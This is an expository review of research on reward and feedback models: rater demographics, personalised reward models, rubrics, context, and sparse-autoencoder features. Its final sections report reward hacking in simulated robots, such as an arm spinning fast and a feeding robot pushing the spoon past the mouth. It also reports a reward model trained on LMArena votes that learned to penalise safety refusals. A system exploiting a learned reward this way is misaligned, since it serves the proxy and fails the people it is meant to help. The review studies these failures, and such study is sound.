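| Method | What the person provides | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| FERL | About ten traces per feature, plus corrections or demonstrations | Accuracy of the learned reward, and behaviour |
| Learned driving feature | 100 choices between trajectories | Prediction of the person's later choices |
| Questions about features | Choices, judgements of each feature and a description | Probability given to the best option |
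| Naming ambiguous features | New demonstrations or choices | True reward of the movements the model ranks highest |
| FLEX | Typed corrections and demonstrations | True reward of the robot's behaviour, and user ratings |

Of these robot studies, only the driving experiment tested whether adding a feature helped predict real people's held-out choices. *Masked IRL* (2025), which uses a language model to identify irrelevant parts of the robot's input, also measures how often the reward model predicts the preferred movement, but its preferences come from simulated people.

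The other studies scored the robot against a reward that the researchers had written. This let the researchers measure behaviour precisely, but they had to tell participants what to want. The FERL users knew which features to teach, and the FLEX users corrected the robot to match an assigned preference. A robot's owner would first have to work out what was bothering them. The drivers in Katz and colleagues' study judged by their own preferences and never had to name the missing feature, but each had to give 100 answers.

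## Adding facts about the person who judges

Katz and colleagues could fit a separate feature for each driver because each driver answered 100 questions. Many other datasets pool labels from hundreds or thousands of people, some of whom give only a few. Developers can give a feedback predictor an identifier for the person judging, demographic facts such as age and education, or some of the person's earlier judgements. Demographic facts are attractive because a new user can supply them on a form before giving any feedback.

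### Known raters and new raters

Orlikowski and colleagues compared rater identifiers with demographic facts as model inputs, using 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people in the US. The five tasks were to rate the intimacy of tweets, the sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer reward models have. They gave it either the text alone or the text with four demographic facts about the rater, the rater's identifier, or both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

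When the test texts were new but the raters had appeared in the training data, the demographic facts improved predictions slightly on all five tasks, and the identifier improved them much more. When the raters were new, neither made a noticeable difference, even though the training data included nearly all of the texts.

An identifier helps only with known raters, because the model can apply what it learned from their earlier ratings. The training data held about 29 to 35 ratings per person in four of the tasks and 244 in the safety task. The identifier helped most on texts that people disagreed about, where it brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual spread.

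Demographics had helped with known raters, so it is more surprising that they failed with new ones. This seems to be because a rare combination of facts can identify a single rater. Among the people who rated intimacy, 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high-school education or less. If the training data includes his description with some 30 of his ratings, the model can learn his rating habits and apply them when the description comes up again.

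To check this, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination was unique in the test set with raters who had the most common combinations. The unique raters showed the largest gains, and the others showed no consistent gain. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly. The result for new raters is only weak evidence against this, because the model has few similar people to learn from when a profile is rare.

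The test on new raters could also have missed small group differences. The model learned from only 86 people in the safety task and about 180 in each of the intimacy and offensiveness tasks. The sentiment task had 1,036 people, but all of them were aged 50 or over.

### Demographics in a prompt

Developers can also skip the training and ask a language model how a person of a certain age or race would judge a text. The model must then rely on what it already associates with such people.

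Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested adding facts about the rater with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks. They tried every combination of the five to nine attributes in each dataset. For four of the tasks, they measured the models' agreement with the real raters using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

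Agreement, measured by kappa, was usually highest with one to three attributes and lower with the full set. On toxicity, adding LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 with no attributes to 0.323. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

The peak at three attributes is partly due to selection. The paper compares the best set of each size, and the toxicity data's eight attributes make 56 sets of three but only one set of eight. The best of 56 noisy scores will tend to look better than it is. However, selection alone would favour sets of four, of which there are 70, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

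Comparing the full set with no attributes avoids this problem, because neither was picked as the best of many. The four tasks and five models give 20 such comparisons. The full set was significantly worse in 12, significantly better in two and not clearly different in six. The paper's conclusion that the full set never helps is therefore too strong. On toxicity, the full set raised Qwen's kappa from 0.157 to 0.240. On the fifth task, recognising emotions, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 60%.

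But in this comparison, adding attributes also changed the question, from how the model would rate the text to how a particular kind of person would rate it. On politeness, Llama's kappa fell to between 0.237 and 0.282 whichever single attribute the prompt mentioned, so the change of question may have lowered kappa more than the mention of race did.

A fairer test of whether extra attributes hurt is to compare the full set with the average result for a single attribute. Both prompts then ask the same question, and neither result is the best of many. The table counts models, using the paper's figures:

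| Task | Full set against no attributes | Full set against the average single attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 worse, 3 unclear, 1 better | 5 higher |
| Sentiment | 4 worse, 1 unclear | 5 lower |
| Politeness | 4 worse, 1 better | 3 lower, 2 higher |
| Offensiveness | 3 worse, 2 unclear | 1 lower, 1 equal, 3 higher |

The full set scored higher than the average single attribute in 10 of 20 cases, lower in nine and the same in one. Many of these differences are small, and they don't support a general rule that more attributes lower the score. The effect seems to depend on the task.

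It is also hard to know in advance which attributes to include. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked the attributes by how strongly each influenced the human ratings, and compared this ranking with how well each attribute worked in a prompt. None of the 25 correlations was significant. A developer would need labelled data to choose the attributes, and could use the same data to train a model instead.

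Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection, asking the same question with and without a profile before it. For each text, they compared the model's predicted distribution of ratings with the real distribution for the group in the profile. Adding the profile improved predictions from 10 of the 11 base models, which are trained only to continue text. It had almost no average effect on predictions from the 12 models further trained to follow instructions.

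That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black rater moved its offensiveness predictions further from Black raters' real judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 above the overall mean, and the profile exaggerated this difference by raising the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the mean, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

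### Evidence that richer profiles help

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that earlier studies used too few facts about each rater. Their own models predict individual judgements of hate speech and toxicity from the text and a longer list of facts about the rater, including political ideology. Their training method moves the model's internal representations of two raters closer together when the raters agree about a text and further apart when they disagree.

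They measured success by F1, which combines the share of predicted hate-speech labels that are correct with the share of actual hate-speech labels that the model finds. On hate speech, F1 was 0.725 with the facts and 0.415 with the text alone. On toxicity, it was 0.645 with the facts and 0.486 without them.

Much of this gap comes from a weak baseline. The text-only model learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones. Its score also depended heavily on the system that converted the text into numbers. With BERT or RoBERTa instead, the text-only model reached about 0.70 on hate speech, and the demographic model's advantage shrank to about one point. On toxicity, an advantage of three to four points remained.

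The remaining gain could still come from recognising individuals, because the same raters appear in the training and test data. Eight facts with four possible values each would make 65,536 combinations, far more than the 2,315 raters in the hate-speech training data. A longer list of facts would therefore identify people better even if the model learned nothing about groups from it.

Demographics may have a real advantage here, though, because the data contain few labels per person, on average about ten for hate speech and seven for toxicity. Zhang and Çöltekin also trained a model with a separate output for each rater, which scored only 0.608 on hate speech. Ten labels are probably too few to learn one person's habits, while demographic facts let a model combine labels from similar people. Testing on new raters would show whether this happened.

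*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network with several specialised parts, called experts. For each prediction, the network selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. It did best on datasets where people disagreed a lot. On toxicity, it had a lower average error than every rival system in every demographic group. On chatbot safety, where demographics had little influence on the ratings, a version of Orlikowski and colleagues' model did better.

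These results don't isolate the value of demographics either. The network also learns a representation of each rater, and between 40% and 92% of raters across the datasets appear in both training and test data. One of the models it beat on toxicity also used raters' identities and demographics, so some of the advantage must come from the network's design. Still, the toxicity data had the lowest overlap and by far the most raters, 17,172. The network's clear advantage there is some evidence that a model can learn group patterns if it is trained on enough raters.

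### Past judgements as features

Unlike an identifier, a sample of a person's past judgements can help the model even if that person was not in the training data. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this by training on half of the raters and predicting the other half's judgements. For each new rater, the model received demographic facts, some of the rater's earlier ratings, a "value profile", or no information about the rater. A value profile is a short description of the rater's values that another language model writes from those earlier ratings.

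The researchers measured the usable information in each input by how much it lowered the log loss on held-out ratings. On all four of their large datasets, past ratings significantly improved the predictions. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings, in a form that people can read and check.

Demographics generally added little. The clear exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics contained more usable information than value profiles. Demographic facts can therefore help predict new people's responses when those facts are closely tied to the question.

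Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters by their value profiles. Using only two groups preserved 60% of the usable information in a dataset of toxicity ratings and 51% in the opinion survey. Judgements in these datasets fall into a few broad patterns, but the usual demographic categories capture those patterns poorly in the toxicity data.

The relevance of the past judgements also matters. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others decide whether the writer was in the wrong. They predicted each commenter's verdict on a new conflict from the post and a selection of the commenter's other comments in the forum. Some of these comments were demographic, meaning they mentioned things like the commenter's age or gender.

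| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Five random | 67.1% | 58.1% |
| Up to five demographic | 67.4% | 58.6% |
| Five most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that always predicted a verdict in the writer's favour would be right about 70% of the time, which is better than every row except the last. The same model would score only about 41% on macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight. The five most similar comments improved macro F1 by 6.6 points, and the demographic comments improved it by 2.6.

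Henderson and colleagues obtained demographic facts by searching for comments with phrases such as "I'm 22", and those comments also contained other material. The result therefore shows that relevant comments work better than comments that mention demographics, but not necessarily better than a list of the demographic facts alone. A comment about a similar conflict may also reveal how the person judged that conflict, which would be especially useful.

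### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model can give the same answer different scores for different users. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, learn these scores from each user's past choices. The score that user $u$ gives to answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

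Here $e(x, y)$ is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the answer, and $V$ combines them into a few features. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's adjustment to them. Because the adjustment changes how much each feature counts, it doesn't cancel out when the user compares two answers.

The researchers tested this on 200 users from Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices between chatbot answers. The users had a median of 225 choices each. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices correctly, and the new model about 67.0%. But setting every personal adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the gain came from the shared weights. Personal adjustments didn't help even for users with at least 250 choices, and they gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, a second dataset with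 far fewer choices per user.

For new users, the shared weights alone were 2.9 points more accurate than the original reward model. Fitting a personal adjustment to five of a new user's choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because five choices contain more noise than information about the person's tastes. With more choices, the adjustment no longer lowered accuracy, but it was never more accurate than the shared weights alone.

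To check whether the method could detect personal tastes at all, Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who often wanted opposite things. A single set of weights predicted 52% of their choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal tastes, but it could still miss weak ones, or ones that the existing reward model's numbers don't represent well.

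Earlier results for a method called LoRe showed higher accuracy from personal weights. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers said in private correspondence that a bug in their data preparation had affected those figures. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe was 99.5% accurate on its training data but only about 61% on held-out choices, worse than the reward model it started from.

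Other experiments have been more favourable. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user profile to reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject area. The largest gain was 7.38%, but the benefit depended on the underlying language model.

### Group differences and individual differences

Two groups can clearly differ on average even if group membership is a poor predictor of any one person's ratings. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people rate offensiveness on a five-point scale, and their averages are 2.9 and 3.1. Within each group, people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the groups is about nine times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. But group membership explains only 0.01 of the variance of 0.26 between people, or about 4%. An identifier for each person could explain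 nearly all of that variance, given enough past ratings.

If the groups averaged 2 and 4 instead, as they might on a divisive political question, group membership would explain 80% of the variance. This fits the results of Sorensen and colleagues, who found that political affiliation was useful in an opinion survey but demographics added little elsewhere.

The form of the feedback probably also matters. Knowing that someone rates harshly helps a model predict that person's ratings, but not their choices between two answers, where the harshness cancels out. Past choices help only if the person's tastes differ consistently from other people's. This may partly explain why past ratings improved prediction in Sorensen and colleagues' study while personal weights added nothing in Eldagla and colleagues'.

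Training can also correct false assumptions about groups, which a prompt alone can't do. A prompted model that predicts higher offensiveness ratings from women will do so for every woman. Training on women's actual ratings can bring its predictions in line with the real difference, which is close to zero, provided the data include enough women to distinguish a group pattern from the habits of a few individuals.

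A developer could start a new chatbot user on the shared reward model and collect that user's choices, then switch to personal weights once those weights predict the user's held-out choices better than the shared ones do.

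## Adding context and named qualities to language-model reward models

Developers can give a chatbot's reward model information that isn't in the prompt or the answer, such as what the user needs the answer for. They can also measure something already in the text, such as whether the answer contains a safety warning, and give the model the result. Only outside information can raise the maximum accuracy the model can reach, but people can use measurements of the text to see why one answer scored higher than another.

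### How much room is left

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% across six areas. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) still described it as the state of the art among reward models that output a single score.

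On factual questions, Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the correct answer from four 84.6% of the time. Choosing between two answers is easier, and the equivalent score on pairs would be between 85% and 95%, depending on how many of the three wrong answers it rates above the correct one when it errs. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

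Programs checked the precise instructions, people checked every mathematics and safety example, and two language models had to agree on each factual label, so these labels don't depend on a rater's taste. If the labels are correct, a reward model could in principle get all of them right.

The maximum possible agreement with ordinary raters is much lower. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite studies in which two people choosing between the same two answers agreed about 65% of the time. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, always predicting the majority's choice would match 77% of individual choices. If they agreed completely on 30% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would match 65%.

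In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Community Alignment, the dataset that Eldagla and colleagues used for personal weights. The best model correctly predicted 68.7% of held-out choices. This figure is only roughly comparable to the 65% agreement, which comes from other datasets, but a model that sees only the prompt and the answers may have little room to improve on such data.

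A model can also predict raters well and still fail on verified labels. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The model chose the correct answer on 8.9% of the safety examples in RewardBench 2, where the correct answer is the one that refuses. This is far below chance. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, and the model had learned that preference.

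Higher accuracy on verified labels doesn't always produce a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score and the quality of the answers it selected from 16 candidates. In reinforcement learning, however, suitable reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similar results.

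### Stating the user's purpose or a criterion

The best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues argue that much disagreement between raters comes from such unstated context. They separate a reward model's error into two parts:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in value between two answers, and $\hat\Delta$ is the model's estimate of it. The true context is $c$, and the assumed context is $\hat c$. The first term on the right is the error in the estimate when the model uses $c$. The second is the change in the estimate when the model uses $\hat c$ instead.

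Suppose a technical answer is worth 2 points more to a doctor than a simple one. The reward model would estimate this difference at 1.5 points if its input said the reader was a doctor. Without that context, it estimates −1, as if the reader were a layperson. Stating the context would remove 2.5 points of this 3-point error.

To test whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the context always determines which answer is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. Each of two stated criteria favors a different answer, so a model that isn't given the criterion can't predict the preference better than chance.

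Without context, all the models scored about 50%, as the design guarantees. With a one-sentence criterion, an ordinary 13-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.6% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1%. A description of the user's situation helped less, with the same models scoring 77.3% and 74.8%, probably because they also had to work out what the situation implied. A smaller model the researchers trained on similar examples scored 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with situations.

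GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset, which the researchers designed to be easy once the context was known. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with its labels at least 95% of the time. The large gains therefore show that reward models can use context, but they don't measure how often context decides real preferences.

On 1,000 real votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, the gains were smaller. An added context raised an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 77.6% to 79.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 72.0% to 77.1%. GPT-4 guessed these contexts from the prompt and the two answers, so they contained no outside information about the user, unlike the stored facts that improved predictions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, the contexts it wrote raised the specially trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 90.9%. This is weak evidence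 about real use, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it.

Models may also ignore the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues told the models to rate poor answers higher, which should have reversed their choices. The 13-billion-parameter reward model still agreed with the original votes 71.9% of the time, and even GPT-4 Turbo agreed 39.3% of the time. If an added input doesn't improve accuracy, developers should check whether changing it alters the model's choices.

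### Rubrics

A rubric lists the requirements that a good answer should meet. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers on which judging by overall impression often fails, for example because the worse answer is much longer. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no requirements for each prompt. If a user asked for a walking tour for elderly people, the requirements might include rest breaks and accessible routes. The annotators didn't see the answers, so their rubrics couldn't reveal which one people had preferred.

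The researchers then tested language models as judges with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric. Human rubrics produced accuracies about 27 percentage points higher than the models' own. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison on the same pairs, using the human rubrics with only one of the judges:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
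|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% | not tested |

A rubric that the judge writes from the prompt adds no information, and it made little difference to overall accuracy. But on the 80 or so safety pairs, GPT-OSS-120B's own rubric lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 48.8%, while the human rubric raised it to 92.5%. Sun and colleagues argue that models tend to list general qualities such as clarity, which both answers may have. Human rubrics more often name the specific requirement that distinguishes two similar answers.

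GPT-OSS-120B's 28-point gain probably overstates the benefit of human rubrics in ordinary use, because the benchmark's designers selected pairs that mislead judges, which lowers accuracy without a rubric. People must also write a rubric for every prompt, which is impractical when a reward model scores millions of answers during training.

### Reference answers and tool results

A reference answer is a solution that the reward model can compare with the chatbot's answer. For a mathematics problem, a perfect solver could work out everything in the reference from the question, but having it means the reward model doesn't need to solve the problem. A mistaken reference can make a correct answer look wrong, so developers need to know how reliable their references are.

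Some tools also add no information beyond the prompt and answer. For example, a simple program can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u". Programs like this one determined the labels for precise instructions in RewardBench 2, so a reward model that received the programs' results could get nearly all of those examples right, compared with 66.3% for Skywork-Reward-V2. A web search, by contrast, can supply facts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer.

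### Scores for named qualities

Developers can build a fixed list of criteria and learn how much each one matters, instead of asking people for a rubric each time. Sun and colleagues did this with about 36,600 human preferences from the public HelpSteer3 dataset. A language model compared pairs of answers and proposed criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. A small network then learned which criteria apply to each prompt.

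For each criterion, a judge decides whether each answer passes and which answer is better. If only answer $A$ passes, the criterion contributes 1 point in its favour. If both pass or both fail, it contributes nothing. The judge's view of which answer is better then adds or subtracts 0.25. The total for $A$ over $B$ is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the result for criterion $i$, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to prompt $x$. Training uses the same penalty as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

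Suppose only $A$ includes a needed safety warning, and both answers are well organised, $B$ slightly more so. Comparing $A$ with $B$ gives 1.25 for the warning and −0.25 for organisation. If the combined weights are 2 for the warning and 1 for organisation, $F = 2.25$, and the predicted chance that $A$ wins is 90%. A developer can see that the warning decided the comparison and can change its weight.

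After each round of training, the method looks for pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or with little confidence. A language model proposes new criteria for these pairs, and the method then removes criteria that add little. Like the campus robot's algorithm, it finds new features by using the feedback that its current ones can't explain.

With six criteria per prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench as the judge, almost the same as with human rubrics. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 61.0%. The judge could already apply good criteria, and it could learn which ones to apply from past preferences alone. Human rubrics were still clearly better on safety, at 92.5% against 83.8%.

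RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, so the learned criteria may suit the benchmark unusually well. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but this wouldn't remove the influence of habits shared by HelpSteer3's raters. The method also uses a lot of compute, because it calls a large language model separately for each criterion.

### Features from a model's activations

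Developers can also look for features inside the language model itself. At each layer, the model represents a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one recognisable idea. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

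Here $x$ is the list of activations and $z$ is the list of new features. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ are learned. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, so the few remaining entries have to preserve as much of $x$ as possible. Many of the resulting features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as programming or illegal advice, although training does not guarantee this.

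The autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so they contain no new information. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, they usually contain less.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM from these features. They trained an autoencoder on ordinary web text, attached it halfway through a language model with 8 billion parameters, and discarded the later layers. The autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features, with weights learned from human preferences.

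Developers can therefore trace a score to particular features. GPT-4o described each feature after reading texts that activated it. A feature for harmful advice had a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations had a positive weight. These descriptions are approximate. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature also activated on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

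The researchers also changed the weight of one safety feature. This raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged. The test did not measure whether the model chose better answers.

The table compares SARM on RewardBench 2 with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series and with the later Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Area | SARM | Ordinary Skywork model | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
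|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 69.7 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 60.1 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Staying on topic | 96.0 | 94.1 | 98.4 |
| Several correct answers | 79.6 | 71.7 | 81.2 |
| Average | 73.6 | 71.8 | 84.1 |

SARM's score is the highest only among the models selected for comparison in its paper, which describes the score as the best overall. In Malik and colleagues' ranking, 17 models scored higher. About 1.3 points of SARM's 1.8-point lead over the ordinary model come from questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". This category has only 102 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average.

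When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the average fell to 68.4, so the pretrained features were better than arbitrary ones. A more direct test of the autoencoder would compare SARM with the same shortened language model fitted with an ordinary scoring layer. Still, the results suggest that developers can make a reward model easier to inspect without losing much accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2 also has 8 billion parameters, so its lead of more than ten points suggests that training matters far more than this change in design.

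### Reward models trained on few labels

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to train reward models on about 1,000 labelled comparisons. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. For example, a feature active in 40% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones would score 0.3. They then selected the 128 features most typical of preferred answers and the 128 most typical of rejected ones.

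Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. SparseRM measures how far an answer's activations point in each of the 256 directions, then feeds these numbers to a small scoring network. The language model stays fixed, so SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as ordinary reward models.

With a 9-billion-parameter language model, SparseRM was more accurate than all the ordinary reward models on a test of truthfulness and more accurate than most of them on two tests of safety. All the models had the same small amount of training data. Liu and colleagues also tried other inputs to the scoring network:

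| Input | SafeRLHF (safety) | Red-Teaming (safety) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The autoencoder's own feature values | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| All the activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The full activations did as well as or slightly better than the selected directions, and random directions were only one to three points behind. SparseRM's good results with 1,000 labels therefore seem to come mainly from reusing a fixed language model's activations. Selecting meaningful features adds little to accuracy, but it makes the model easier to inspect.

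The selected directions may be more useful when the reward model has to judge a chatbot's new answers. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter training examples that a language model had written for itself. After training, the language model scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7% with the version that used all the activations, and 78.1% with no filter. On the other two tests, filtering with SparseRM scored 0.9 and 0.3 points higher than filtering with all the activations. The researchers suggest that the selected directions change less between human-labelled data and the model's own writing. SparseRM had the advantage on all three tests, but the differences are small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

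### How much a few readable features can predict

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find what people's choices in existing datasets depend on. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. For each dataset, an autoencoder then represented these differences with 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis".

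To check each description, the researchers had another language model use it to label 300 new pairs, then compared the labels with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The researchers then predicted people's choices from the features alone. Averaged over five datasets, the AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. Since 0.5 is chance, the features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The share varied widely:

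| Dataset | Readable features (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | Share of the advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The original embeddings had an average AUC of about 0.70, so roughly two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model existed before the autoencoder was used. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings rarely show whether an answer is correct. The features would probably recover less of the advantage on such questions.

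The embeddings also left out the prompt. Adding it, along with terms for how the prompt and answer interact, raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726. Answers often repeat the important parts of a request, so the prompt may add little new information. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, where the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

Readable features can also help developers find the training examples that cause a problem. In the LMArena data, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety examples in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss in other areas.

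## Features that predict feedback but should not guide behaviour

A nuisance feature correlates with feedback in the data but is not part of what the person wants, like the door colours that matched door sizes in the delivery-robot test. Adding such a feature to the reward model's input can raise held-out accuracy, because the test data usually contain the same correlation as the training data. But a system trained to maximise the predicted score may learn behaviour that has a lot of the nuisance feature and little of what people want.

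### High accuracy and failed robots

Tien and colleagues studied this problem with the itch-scratching robot described earlier and two other simulated robots, one that had to reach a target and one that had to feed a person. They used a known "true" reward, rather than people, to decide which of two recorded movements was better. To get recordings of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of a skilled controller's actions with random ones. Comparing every pair of 324 recordings gave 52,326 comparisons.

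| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the failed behaviour scored higher under the learned reward than the successful behaviour did (45.0 versus 3.4 for reaching), so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures.

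The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. The true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it uses. But in the recordings, speed happened to correlate slightly with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight.

A small weight like this does little harm on the recordings. Suppose it adds 0.1 points per unit of speed, and speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5 units. Speed then changes a step's score by at most half a point, which rarely changes which recording scores higher. But an arm that spins at 100 units gains 10 points per step, so if reaching the target earns only 3, spinning scores higher. The real reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. It scored the folded arm higher only when the arm was also spinning, at speeds far outside the training data.

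The feeding robot failed because of a feature that did matter to the task. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon was in front of the person's face, where moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the head.

A reward model can have low test error while the system trained on it has high regret, meaning it earns much less reward than the best possible behaviour would. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret. But at any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow a mismatch, mainly because optimisation leads the system into situations that were rare in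 the data.

### Removing, hiding and adding features

The reaching arm's reward model received 13 numbers as input, but only five of them affected the true reward. The arm performed far better when Tien and colleagues removed the other eight, which included the speeds. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of these nuisance features they left in.

Removing the nuisance features also slightly raised held-out accuracy, so in this case an ordinary test would have favoured the right feature set. Accuracy was misleading in other experiments, where some reward models trained on noisy preferences matched or beat the accuracy of a model trained on perfect ones but produced far worse behaviour. Removing nuisance features didn't help the feeding robot, because its main mistake involved a relevant feature.

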